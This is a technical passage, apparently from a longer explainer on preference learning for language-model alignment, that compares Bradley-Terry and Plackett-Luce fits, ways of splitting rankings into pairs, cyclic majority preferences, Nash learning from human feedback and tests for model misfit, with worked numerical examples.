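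In the running example, suppose raters still choose the winner with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 but order the other two responses at random. Fitting the full ranking gives strengths of 0.44, 0.30 and 0.26, which understate the differences, while the best-of-3 loss recovers the correct values.

Careless lower ranks are unlikely to explain the TinyStories result, because GPT-4o had to give the same complete order twice. Another possible explanation is that the model assumes the wrong kind of random noise. *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification* shows with simulated data that this can make estimates drift from rank to rank, even if respondents rank carefully.

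The filter may have introduced this kind of error. If GPT-4o's two rankings of A, B and C were independent draws from the running example's Plackett-Luce distribution, they would agree 20 per cent of the time. Among the rankings that survived, A would come first in 64 per cent, B in 26 and C in 10, instead of 50, 30 and 20. The surviving rankings would no longer follow Plackett-Luce exactly, so Theorem 4's condition would fail even if the judge had satisfied it. Filtering also removes the close calls, where a graded order might have given the model more information than the winner alone.

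The number of passes over the data may matter as well. At 32 lists per step, one pass through 5,000 lists takes about 156 steps, so the 5,000 warm-up steps alone make about 32 passes. Each list has one fixed ranking, so with that much repetition a model can memorise the order of the losing responses without learning to write better stories.

GPT-4o both produced the rankings and judged the results, so part of every method's gain may reflect GPT-4o's own preferences. The 110-million-parameter model, which writes children's stories, is also very different from the systems that developers train on preferences today. No independent replication of the ranking experiment seems to have appeared. *Beyond Pairwise* reports gains from ranked data on language models, but attributes them to combining rankings with a suitable choice model, which need not be Plackett-Luce.

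## Splitting rankings into pairs: the InstructGPT practice

To train the reward model for InstructGPT, its 2022 model for following instructions, OpenAI collected rankings but split them into pairs and fitted Bradley-Terry instead of using a ranking loss. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the roughly 33,000 training prompts produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

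At first the researchers shuffled all these pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass. A response from a list of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass could train the model on the same text eight times. They solved the overfitting by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step. This also saved computing time, because the model processed each response only once.

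Many later studies keep far fewer pairs from each ranking. *Beyond Pairwise* notes that academic work often scores several responses with a reward model and trains on only the highest and lowest. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model writes several responses to a prompt, scores each from 0 to 5, and learns from the best and worst. This is attractive because one pair per prompt fits ordinary DPO, and a wide gap in quality makes a wrong label less likely.

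### Four ways to choose the pairs

The choice of pairs changes the strengths that a Bradley-Terry fit converges to, even with unlimited data. In the running example, A, B and C have strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the true odds of A against B are 5 to 3, or 1.67. The table shows how often each scheme records A above B and B above A, and the resulting Bradley-Terry strengths.

| Pairs kept from each ranking | A above B | B above A | Odds | Fitted strengths of A, B, C |
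|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1.67 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 |
| First against each of the others | 0.500 | 0.300 | 1.67 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 |
| Best against worst | 0.200 | 0.086 | 2.33 | 0.596, 0.255, 0.149 |
| Adjacent places | 0.425 | 0.289 | 1.47 | 0.457, 0.315, 0.228 |

Using all pairs works because every ranking orders A and B, and under Plackett-Luce, A ranks above B with the Bradley-Terry probability. Comparing only the winner with the others also works. It compares A with B only when one of them comes first, and their probabilities of coming first, 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, are in the ratio that Bradley-Terry requires.

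The same argument applies to every later place, because under Luce's axiom the odds stay at 5 to 3 while A and B are both still available. A developer can therefore compare each pick with everything ranked below it, at all stages or only some, and still recover the true strengths. In *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Don't Repeat the Moves*, Saha and Gaillard (2024) compare the winner with the rest to decide which products to show shoppers. They prove confidence bounds for the resulting pair probabilities, even though their algorithm keeps changing the selection in response to earlier choices.

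Best-against-worst pairs are biased because the result decides whether the pair is recorded. A is recorded as beating B if A comes first, with probability 0.5, and B then loses to C, with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. B is recorded as beating A if B comes first, with probability 0.3, and A then loses to C, with probability 0.2/0.7 = 0.286. The chances of coming first are in the correct ratio of 5 to 3, but the chances of coming last multiply that ratio by 1.4, because a weaker response is more likely to come last.

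With lists of three whose strengths sum to 1, fitting Bradley-Terry to the best-against-worst pairs replaces each strength $s$ by $s/(1-s)$. This gives A, B and C strengths of 1, 0.43 and 0.25 before rescaling. The model fits these pairs perfectly, so a check of the fit would not reveal the distortion. The gap in reward grows by 66 per cent between A and B and by 33 per cent between B and C, so no single change to $\beta$ can correct both.

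Longer lists make the distortion worse. If a list contains A, B and several responses as strong as C, the odds of A against B in best-against-worst pairs are 3 for a list of four and 6.3 for a list of nine, compared with true odds of 1.67. These figures apply to raters whose judgements vary, whether people or AI judges. A reward model that always returns the same scores puts A above B every time, so there are no such odds to distort. Keeping only the best and worst responses then mostly affects which differences in quality the policy learns from.

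Using only adjacent pairs has the opposite bias. In a list of three, every pair is either adjacent or best against worst, so comparing A with B on adjacent pairs alone leaves out the rankings A, C, B and B, C, A, in which one is two places above the other. A wins more of these than B, so leaving them out understates A's lead.

### Ties and star ratings

Keeping all pairs is safe for complete rankings but not for incomplete ones. In *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank*, Khetan and Oh (2016) study partial orders, such as when a user gives several films the same number of stars. They point out that estimates from all the implied pairs can stay wrong no matter how much data there is.

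In the running example, suppose a rater marks the top two responses as good and the last as bad, without ordering the top two. A then beats B only when B comes last, which happens in 32.5 per cent of rankings. B beats A only when A comes last, which happens in 16.1 per cent. The odds of A beating B are therefore 2.02 instead of 1.67. An AI judge that scores responses from 0 to 5 will often produce ties, so developers who extract every pair from such scores may have this problem without noticing.

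Khetan and Oh address this by comparing whole groups, here the two good responses against the bad one, and using the Plackett-Luce probability of that outcome. As with POLPO, this requires summing over possible orders, so they offer a series of estimators that trade accuracy against computing time. In their simulations, splitting partial orders into pairs reduced accuracy considerably, whether they used every pair or only a subset chosen to avoid the bias.

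### What one ranking is worth

The pairs from one ranking are not independent evidence, even when the choice of pairs causes no bias. If a rater ranks A above B and B above C, the ranking must also put A above C. If the three verdicts were independent, 21 per cent of raters in the running example would give circular answers, which a ranking rules out.

Treating pairs from the same ranking as independent doesn't shift the fitted strengths, but it makes them look more certain than they are. With 1,000 rankings of A, B and C, the standard error of A's log-odds against B is 0.060 when fitted to all 3,000 pairs. Software that assumes independence would report 0.054, and its 95 per cent confidence intervals would contain the true value only about 92 per cent of the time. For lists of nine equally strong responses, the true standard error is 1.8 times the reported one.

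Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compare splitting with the full-ranking loss. They assume that Plackett-Luce holds and that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the response, with unknown weights $\theta^*$. In a language model, these features would come from the network with its last layer removed. With $n$ rankings of $K$ responses, they prove that the full-ranking estimate satisfies

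$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\| \le C\sqrt{\frac{K^4\,(d + \log(1/\delta))}{\gamma^2\, n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, leaving out a small regularisation term. The norm on the left counts errors most heavily in directions that the data cover well. $C$ is a constant, and $\gamma$ shrinks when the rewards can differ by a lot. The bound for the split estimate has the same form without the $K^4$ and with a different $\gamma$. Both errors therefore shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many rankings halve them.

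Taken literally, the $K^4$ factor would make the full-ranking bound 81 times as large as the pairwise bound for lists of nine. Zhu and colleagues think this probably reflects a loose proof, and their large-sample result supports that view. As $n$ grows, the full-ranking estimate has lower variance than the pairwise estimate, because splitting ignores the dependence between pairs.

How much smaller is easy to work out when all $K$ responses are equally strong. Picking one response from $m$ then gives as much information as $2(m-1)/m$ independent comparisons of two. A full ranking consists of such picks with $m = K, K-1, \dots, 2$, so it is worth

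$$\sum_{m=2}^{K} \frac{2(m-1)}{m} = 2\left(K - 1 - \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{3} - \dots - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

comparisons. A similar calculation gives $3K(K-1)/(2(K+1))$ for a Bradley-Terry fit to all the pairs.

| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth with the full-ranking loss | Worth with all pairs | Worth of the first choice only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 1.33 |
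| 4 | 6 | 3.83 | 3.60 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.34 | 10.80 | 1.78 |

Splitting a ranking into pairs loses little information. OpenAI's method would need about 6 per cent more rankings to match the full-ranking loss for lists of four, and 14 per cent more for lists of nine. The number of pairs greatly overstates the information in a ranking, since the 36 pairs from a list of nine are worth only about 11 independent ones. Keeping only the first-place response loses far more, because a single choice is always worth less than two independent comparisons, however long the list.

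InstructGPT's loss also averages over the pairs in each list, so a list of nine responses has the same total weight as a list of four, although it contains about three times as much information. This causes no bias, because the weight depends on the length of the list and not on how the responses were ranked. But it wastes some of the information in the longer lists.

Other theoretical work also finds that the value of a ranking grows roughly in proportion to the number of places recorded. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (Negahban, Oh and colleagues, 2017) estimates the tastes of many users at once and finds that a full ordering of $k$ items cuts the required sample by a factor of $k$. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) finds a similar reduction in the number of questions put to raters for small $K$. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) and *Active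 Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) find that, when an algorithm chooses what to ask next, ranking the top $m$ items instead of identifying only the winner makes learning about $m$ times as efficient.

But better estimates don't guarantee a better policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which always choosing the one with the highest fitted reward leaves an average shortfall of at least 0.1, however many comparisons there are. This happens because the fitted reward can be too high for a response that raters have hardly ever compared, and the policy then picks that response. Switching from pairs to full rankings doesn't solve the problem, since pairs are a special case of rankings, but lowering the estimated reward of rarely compared responses does.

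### Better in theory, no better in practice

According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026), Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) prove that longer rankings make learning more efficient under Plackett-Luce, provided the learner chooses informative items to rank. But Lee, Yi and Oh also found that splitting the same rankings into pairs and fitting Bradley-Terry ran faster and gave better results than fitting Plackett-Luce.

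The theorem and the experiments can both be right, because the theorem is about how much information raters provide and the experiments are about which loss uses it. A developer who splits a ranking of four into pairs has still collected a ranking of four, and keeps 94 per cent of its value by the calculation above. The remaining difference is so small that practical matters, such as how smoothly training runs, could easily decide which loss does better. The variance comparison also applies only to large samples and a correct model. When Plackett-Luce is false, the two losses can converge on different strengths, as they did with the near-duplicates.

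Katkuri and colleagues ran their own comparison with a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. They had GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can interpret images, rank several pictures of the scene by progress towards the goal. They then trained a reward model on the rankings, either with the Plackett-Luce loss or by splitting each ranking into all its pairs. The table gives the trained robot's final success rate in per cent, averaged over five runs, with Plackett-Luce first and splitting second.

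| Pictures per ranking | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74 / 83 | 40 / 44 | 22 / 36 |
| 4 | 86 / 84 | 48 / 52 | 41 / 45 |
| 5 | 81 / 89 | 54 / 47 | 26 / 7 |

Over all nine settings, Plackett-Luce averaged 52 per cent and splitting 54. The largest gap in Plackett-Luce's favour, 26 per cent against 7, had a p-value of 0.045 on its own but 0.405 after correction for the number of comparisons. Katkuri and colleagues treat this gap as a sign that keeping the whole ranking can help with longer lists. The corrected p-value gives little support for that, and splitting did better in six of the nine settings. Many of the averages have standard errors of 10 to 20 points, so the experiment could not have detected a difference of a few per cent.

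Ranking more pictures didn't clearly help either. A version with only two pictures per query, and the same 728 queries per run, succeeded 89, 39 and 38 per cent of the time on the three tasks. It averaged 55 per cent with far fewer implied comparisons. The drawer task probably left little room for improvement, since the oracle baseline scored only 86 per cent on it.

The choice of pictures seems to have mattered more than the loss. With one ranking of three pictures per round instead of four, and pictures drawn at random, the robot opened the drawer 27 per cent of the time over three runs. It succeeded 93 per cent of the time when the pictures came from different stages of the task. Three nearly identical pictures contain little to learn from, whichever loss is used. This was a small side experiment, but the result fits the condition in Lee, Yi and Oh's theorem.

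### Preferences that are nearly certain

A Bradley-Terry fit also predicts comparisons that no rater has made, and these predictions can be fragile. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) examines how a small error in one preference spreads to others. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of $i$ against $j$ equal the odds of $i$ against $k$ times the odds of $k$ against $j$. If one of these two factors is very large and the other very small, their product depends heavily on their exact values.

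In their example, raters prefer $i$ to $k$ 99 per cent of the time and $k$ to $j$ 2 per cent of the time. Two models trained on these data learn the second preference correctly but miss the first by about one percentage point, one too high and the other too low.

| | $i$ over $k$ | Odds of $i$ against $k$ | Odds of $k$ against $j$ | Predicted $i$ over $j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 99.99% | 9,999 | 0.0204 | 99.5% |
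| The data | 99% | 99 | 0.0204 | 66.9% |
| Model 2 | 98.01% | 49.3 | 0.0204 | 50.1% |

Xu and Kankanhalli report 96 per cent for the first model, but their formula gives 99.5 per cent. One model almost always ranks $i$ above $j$, while the other favours neither.

Such cases are uncommon but not negligible. If each of the two known preferences were drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the error in the prediction would be more than twice the error in the first preference in about 7 per cent of cases, and more than ten times in 0.3 per cent. The preferences in the running example are moderate, so an error of one point in A against C changes the prediction for A against B by about 1.1 points.

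Plackett-Luce has the same weakness. According to Katkuri and colleagues, Xu and Kankanhalli also prove that rankings of three or more are less sensitive than pairs. The proof does not establish how often this affects trained language models.

The weakness is another reason to be careful with best-against-worst pairs. These pairs have more lopsided odds than the raters' real preferences, and they leave out most direct comparisons between middling responses. The fit then has to estimate how two middling responses compare from their results against much better or worse ones, where small errors grow most. Keeping all pairs, as OpenAI did, gives a direct comparison of every two responses in the list.

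### The rater's time

OpenAI used long lists to save time, but measurements comparing how long raters take to rank several responses and to judge separate pairs seem hard to find. According to the earlier table, if the responses are about equally good, ranking four of them with the full-ranking loss uses raters' time more efficiently than judging separate pairs when the ranking takes less than 3.8 times as long as judging one pair. For nine responses, the limit is 12.3 times.

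Much of the saving probably comes from reading fewer responses. A rater who judges 3.8 separate pairs reads between seven and eight responses, while one who ranks a list of four reads only four. For a list of nine, the rater reads nine responses instead of about 25, but has to keep all nine in mind, which is harder. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation that people compare no more than seven options, which OpenAI's longest lists exceeded.

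A developer who doubts that raters order the lower places reliably can ask them to rank only the top few. Ranking the best three of nine responses gives as much information as 5.2 independent comparisons, or 42 per cent of what the full ranking gives, and the rater doesn't have to sort the six worst. Pairing each of the three with every response ranked below it causes no bias under Plackett-Luce.

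## Three groups whose rankings form a cycle

When Plackett-Luce holds, training on all the pairs from each ranking gives the same strengths as training on whole rankings. The results can differ in a population of only three groups. Suppose everyone ranks the same three responses to one prompt.

| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

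The first and third groups, together 65 per cent of people, prefer A to B. The first and second, 75 per cent, prefer B to C, and the second and third, 60 per cent, prefer C to A. Every person has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives the same example with three equal groups, where each majority is two thirds.

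No reward can reproduce a majority cycle like this one, because it would need $r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A$. Training will still return an answer, which depends on the method used.

### Four policies from the same people

Start with a Bradley-Terry fit to pairs, with each pair equally common in the data. Write $P(i \succ j)$ for the share of people who prefer $i$ to $j$, and $\sigma$ for the logistic function. The loss is

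$$-\sum_{i \neq j} P(i \succ j)\,\log \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

Setting its derivative with respect to each reward to zero gives one equation per response:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} P(i \succ j)$$

The right-hand side is 0.65 + 0.40 = 1.05 for A, 0.35 + 0.75 = 1.10 for B and 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85 for C. With the rewards centred on zero, the solution is $r_A = 0.07$, $r_B = 0.13$ and $r_C = -0.20$. For $\alpha = 1$, exponentiating and normalising these rewards gives a policy with probabilities 0.35 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.27 for C. DPO on all pairs has the same optimum if the reference model is uniform and $\beta = 1$.

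For the full-ranking loss, let the strengths sum to 1. The average loss is then

$$-0.65\log s_A - 0.75\log s_B - 0.60\log s_C + 0.40\log(1-s_A) + 0.35\log(1-s_B) + 0.25\log(1-s_C)$$

The first three weights are the shares of people who do not rank A, B and C last, respectively, and the other three are the first-place shares. The minimum is at 0.34 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.28 for C. The top-choice loss uses only first places, so its minimum is at the first-place shares, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.

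The fourth policy uses no rewards. It is the Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats on average when each produces a response and a randomly chosen person picks the better one. If it gives A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, each single response must win exactly half the time against it. For A this means $0.5a + 0.65b + 0.40c = 0.5$. Since $a + b + c = 1$, the three conditions simplify to

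$$0.15\,b = 0.10\,c, \qquad 0.25\,c = 0.15\,a, \qquad 0.10\,a = 0.25\,b$$

The solution is 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. Each response's probability is proportional to the majority's margin in the pair that leaves it out.

| Method | A | B | C | Always giving A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry on all pairs | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 53% |
| Full-ranking loss | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 53% |
| Top-choice loss | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 53% |
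| Nash equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 50% |

The methods disagree because they use different facts about the population. B has fewer first places than A, but only 25 per cent of people rank it last, compared with 35 per cent for A. The first two methods take lower places into account, which helps B, whereas the top-choice loss ignores them. The Nash equilibrium depends on pairwise preferences. B beats C by a large margin, so it would do well against any policy that often gave C. The equilibrium therefore often gives A, which beats B.

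At $\alpha = 1$ the first three policies lose only narrowly to their strongest opponent. The differences matter more when a developer sharpens the policy by lowering $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the first two methods always give B, although 65 per cent of people prefer A to B. The top-choice loss always gives A, although 60 per cent prefer C to A.

### When a reward can fit, and when it can only order

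The Bradley-Terry fit predicts that A beats B 48 per cent of the time, B beats C 58 per cent and C beats A 43 per cent. The true figures are 65, 75 and 60 per cent, so each prediction is 17 percentage points too low. The errors are equal because the fitting equations require the errors for each response to cancel. If the fit underrates A against B, it has to overrate A against C by the same amount, and so on around the cycle.

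Some misfit was unavoidable. Under Bradley-Terry, the logarithm of the odds of $i$ against $j$ is $r_i - r_j$. Going around the three responses, these differences cancel:

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) calls the corresponding total in the data the cycle sum. Here it is 0.62 + 1.10 + 0.41 = 2.12. If every pair has been compared and every triangle sums to zero, we can find suitable rewards by setting one response's reward to zero and giving each of the others its log-odds against that response. The zero sums guarantee that the remaining pairs fit too.

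A nonzero sum doesn't always mean a cycle. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.6. The majorities agree on the order A, B, C, but under Bradley-Terry the first two probabilities imply odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 for A against C, or a probability of 0.69. The fitted probabilities are 0.57, 0.57 and 0.63, which preserve the order but are each off by about 3 percentage points.

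When there is no cycle, some reward always gives the majority order, but the Bradley-Terry fit may give a different one. For example, we can remove the third group from the original population, so that 55 per cent rank the responses A, B, C and 45 per cent rank them B, C, A. A majority then prefers A to each of the others, but the fit puts B first and predicts that A beats B only 37 per cent of the time. B gets the higher reward because everyone prefers it to C, whereas only 55 per cent prefer A to C. Munos and colleagues cite a similar failure of Elo ratings in games without cycles.

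*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) connects the exact condition to how a dataset is generated. If each winning response is drawn from one distribution and each losing response is drawn independently from another, Bradley-Terry fits exactly. The reward is then $\log(p_+/p_-)$, where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are a response's probabilities under the winning and losing distributions. Any preferences that Bradley-Terry fits could have arisen this way. If a developer makes the losing response by editing the winning one, the two are no longer independent, which is some reason to check the fit.

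### Why average win rates decide the order

Dividing the fitting equation by the number of opponents shows that the model's average win rate for each response equals the observed one. These averages are 0.525 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.425 for C. A higher reward raises a response's predicted chance of winning against each opponent, so of any two responses, the one with the higher average must also have the higher reward.

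Voting theorists have long called this rule the Borda count. With three candidates, a voter gives two points to the first choice, one to the second and none to the last. A averages 1.05 points, B 1.10 and C 0.85, which are the right-hand sides of the fitting equations. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley-Terry always orders responses by Borda count when every pair is equally common, whether or not the model is true. Their proof covers hidden context, their term for anything that influences raters' judgements but is not given to the reward model. In this population, the hidden context is each person's group, but it could also be the criterion a rater applies. For example, one well-known dataset combines comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both has to average over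 the two.

They also point out that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. People in the first group want A, but B has the highest reward. Suppose a quarter of them (10 per cent of the population) falsely report the ranking A, C, B. B's score falls to 1.00 and C's rises to 0.95, so A comes first with 1.05. But if the whole group does this, C's score rises to 1.25 and C wins, which is the result the group likes least.

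Small changes in the population can also change the winner. If 2 per cent of people move from the second group to the first, A's score overtakes B's, 1.09 to 1.08. A policy that maximises the reward would switch from always giving B to always giving A.

### The answer depends on which pairs raters see

Raters usually compare responses written by a language model, so common responses appear in more pairs. Munos and colleagues show that the fit then matches each response's average win rate against the responses the model produces. With enough data, the sampling distribution doesn't affect the fitted reward gaps if Bradley-Terry is true, but they prove that whenever it is false, some other distribution over the same responses gives different gaps.

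In the three-group population, the sampling can put any of the three responses first.

| Sampling frequencies of A, B, C | Policy at α = 1 | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.35, 0.38, 0.27 | B, A, C |
| 4 : 4 : 1 | 0.44, 0.30, 0.27 | A, B, C |
| 4 : 1 : 4 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | B, C, A |
| 4 : 1 : 1 | 0.35, 0.27, 0.38 | C, A, B |

In the last row, most comparisons involve A, so C, which beats A, gets the highest reward even though nobody's opinion has changed. If a developer now trains the policy towards C and collects new comparisons, C becomes common and B, which beats C, gets the highest reward. Training towards B then gives A the highest reward again. Repeated rounds of RLHF could therefore go around the cycle indefinitely, even though the reward model fits its data as well as it can in every round.

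Keeping only part of each ranking can do even more damage. The last section's best-against-worst scheme would record A over C from the first group, B over A from the second and C over B from the third. A would then beat C in every recorded comparison of the two, although 60 per cent of people prefer C. The other two pairs also reverse the majority preference, so the data form a perfect cycle in the wrong direction.

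### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues propose giving up the reward altogether. They train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. Such a model can represent a cycle, because it scores the two responses together. With enough data and a flexible enough model, its estimates also don't depend on how often each pair appears. The policy is then the solution of

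$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a response from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$. This is a game between two policies, and since both can choose from the same responses, the solution wins at least 50 per cent of the time against any opponent, as *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) notes. An older name for the solution is the von Neumann winner, according to *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). It exists even when no single response beats all the others.

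A language model also needs some way of staying close to its reference model. Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty with weight $\tau$ for each player:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau D_{\text{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. The penalty can change the equilibrium a lot, because win rates differ by much less than rewards often do. With a uniform reference model and $\tau = 0.1$, the equilibrium for the three groups is 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24, compared with 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30 without the penalty.

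Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeatedly improves the policy against a mixture of its current version and the reference model. In a text summarisation test judged by PaLM 2 Large, a Google model from 2023, one version of Nash-MD beat an RLHF baseline 60 per cent of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that this doesn't show their method is better, because the two approaches used different learned models and neither was carefully tuned. More recent work has used the same game outside language, for instance to train image generators in *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026).

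A preference model has to compare responses pair by pair, which takes a lot of computation for long lists. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, reduce this computation by giving each response a vector instead of a single reward. In the simplest version, response $i$ has two coordinates, $(u_i, v_i)$, and the log-odds of $i$ against $j$ are $u_i v_j - v_i u_j$. Setting every $v$ to 1 gives $u_i - u_j$, which is Bradley-Terry. Letting both coordinates vary allows a cycle. The vectors (1, 0) for A, (−1.07, 0.62) for B and (−1.07, −0.41) for C reproduce the population's three win rates almost exactly. Zhang and colleagues report that their model was near-perfectly accurate on datasets built from cyclic preferences, while a Bradley-Terry reward model did no better than guessing.

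Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy reflects diverse preferences better than always choosing the response with the highest reward. This is true in a balanced cycle, where the three groups are equal and the policy gives each response a third of the time. As group sizes change, its probabilities also change gradually, whereas a reward maximiser switches abruptly from one response to another. When 2 per cent of people move from the second group to the first, the equilibrium probabilities become 0.50, 0.16 and 0.34.

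A gains nothing from this change, even though those people moved it from last place to first. C, which they moved down, gains the most. According to Kim and colleagues, the Nash policy is what voting theorists call maximal lotteries, and it fails monotonicity, the requirement that ranking a response higher never makes it less likely. Always choosing the response with the highest Borda count satisfies that requirement.

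The Nash policy doesn't protect minorities either. If there are only two responses and 51 per cent of people prefer one, it always gives that one. In the three-group population, it gives B 20 per cent of the time, although 35 per cent of people rank B first. A developer who wants to match first-place shares therefore needs a different method. Population-proportional alignment, which limits each response to its smallest win rate, happens to recover the shares exactly here because the smallest win rates, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, already sum to 1.

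Even without a cycle, the policy with the highest average reward can lose more than half of its comparisons with another policy. In another example from Munos and colleagues, Bradley-Terry holds exactly, with rewards of 0, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$ for three responses. Suppose the developer can only use policies that give the first response twice as often as the second. A policy that gives these two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 has an average reward of 0.73. Always giving the third response has a lower reward, 0.69, but wins 50.5 per cent of comparisons with the mixed policy. This happens because the second response's large reward raises the mixed policy's average, while a comparison records only which response wins.

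### The case for keeping a false model

Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true and predicted win rates, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. Minimising the loss therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the data by this measure. In the milder example, where every win rate is 0.6, the fitted model is inexact but good enough for most purposes, since the order is correct and the average divergence is only 0.002. For the cyclic population, the average divergence is 0.058.

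Even there, B has the highest fitted reward and wins most often when a response's opponent is equally likely to be any of the three. A developer choosing a default answer might reasonably care about this. However, 65 per cent of people prefer A to B, so $r_B > r_A$ should not be read as meaning that people prefer B to A.

Readers can judge whether a fit is good enough only if the developer reports its loss on data not used for training and its errors for individual pairs, which an average can conceal. The cyclic fit puts B above A and A above C, both against the majority, and picks the preferred response in exactly 50 per cent of comparisons. The order A, B, C would raise this to 60 per cent, the most any reward can achieve.

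More data will not eliminate the errors. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues, increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to about 131,000 cut the average error in predicted win rates from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley-Terry model held. When it did not hold, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points, even though the rewards came steadily closer to their best possible values.

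### Testing for misfit

The most direct test is to compute the cycle sum from the raw win rates and check whether it differs from zero by more than chance allows. With $n$ independent comparisons of each pair, its variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{0.65 \times 0.35} + \frac{1}{0.75 \times 0.25} + \frac{1}{0.60 \times 0.40}\right) = \frac{13.9}{n}$$

With 100 comparisons per pair, the standard error is 0.37, and the observed sum of 2.12 is almost six times as large. Milder failures are much harder to detect. When all three win rates are 0.6, the sum is 0.41, and a developer would need about 600 comparisons per pair for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the 5 per cent significance level.

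If the win rates come from rankings, one person's three verdicts are not independent, so the developer should estimate the standard error by resampling people. A list of nine responses contains 84 triangles, and a few will look suspicious by chance. The larger obstacle is that many datasets contain only one verdict per pair, which is not enough to estimate log-odds. The developer then has to collect repeated judgements for at least a sample of prompts.

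Held-out likelihood requires less from the data, but its value has to be compared with another. For a large new sample from the three groups, the average losses would be as follows.

| | Fitted model | Uniform guessing | True probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, per pair | 0.685 | 0.693 | 0.628 |
| Plackett-Luce, per ranking | 1.775 | 1.792 | 1.081 |

Both fits barely improve on guessing, which could also happen if people were indifferent. The evidence of misfit is the gap between the fitted model and the true probabilities. A developer can estimate those probabilities by fitting a more flexible model, such as one with a separate probability for each pair or each ranking. The gap is far larger for whole rankings than for pairs. Plackett-Luce gives half of its probability to the three rankings that nobody chose, including its most likely ranking, B, A, C.

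A gap on real text can also arise because the network cannot distinguish some responses. Dong and colleagues split the excess loss into a part due to this limitation and a part that no reward could remove. They tested this on ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, among other data. As they let the model distinguish more items, the first part shrank and the second grew, because items that had been merged became separate alternatives that could form cycles. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The cycle sum of the raw win rates doesn't mix these two causes, since it doesn't involve a network.

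The last test is to refit the model on shorter lists. Under Plackett-Luce, removing a response should leave the odds between the others unchanged. If the rankings are complete, the developer can delete one response from each and recount how often each remaining response comes first.

| Responses kept | Predicted from the full list | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 53% A, 47% B | 65% A, 35% B |
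| B and C | 58% B, 42% C | 75% B, 25% C |
| A and C | 62% A, 38% C | 40% A, 60% C |

Deleting B reverses the order of A and C, because everyone who ranked B first prefers C to A. This version of the test assumes that people would rank the remaining responses in the same order if B were not on the list. A developer has to show some raters the list without B to find out whether its presence changes how they rank A and C.

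For data that contain only pairs, Munos and colleagues' theorem suggests an equivalent check, in which the developer reweights some pairs, refits the model and sees whether the rewards change by more than sampling error. Pukdee and colleagues mention testing directly whether winners and losers are independent, but expect this to be difficult for anything as complex as text.

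## How often panels of raters produce cycles

The cyclic population in the previous section was invented. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*), work out how often such cycles should arise among raters. They first determine when a reward can exist that agrees with the majority.

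### When a reward can follow the majority

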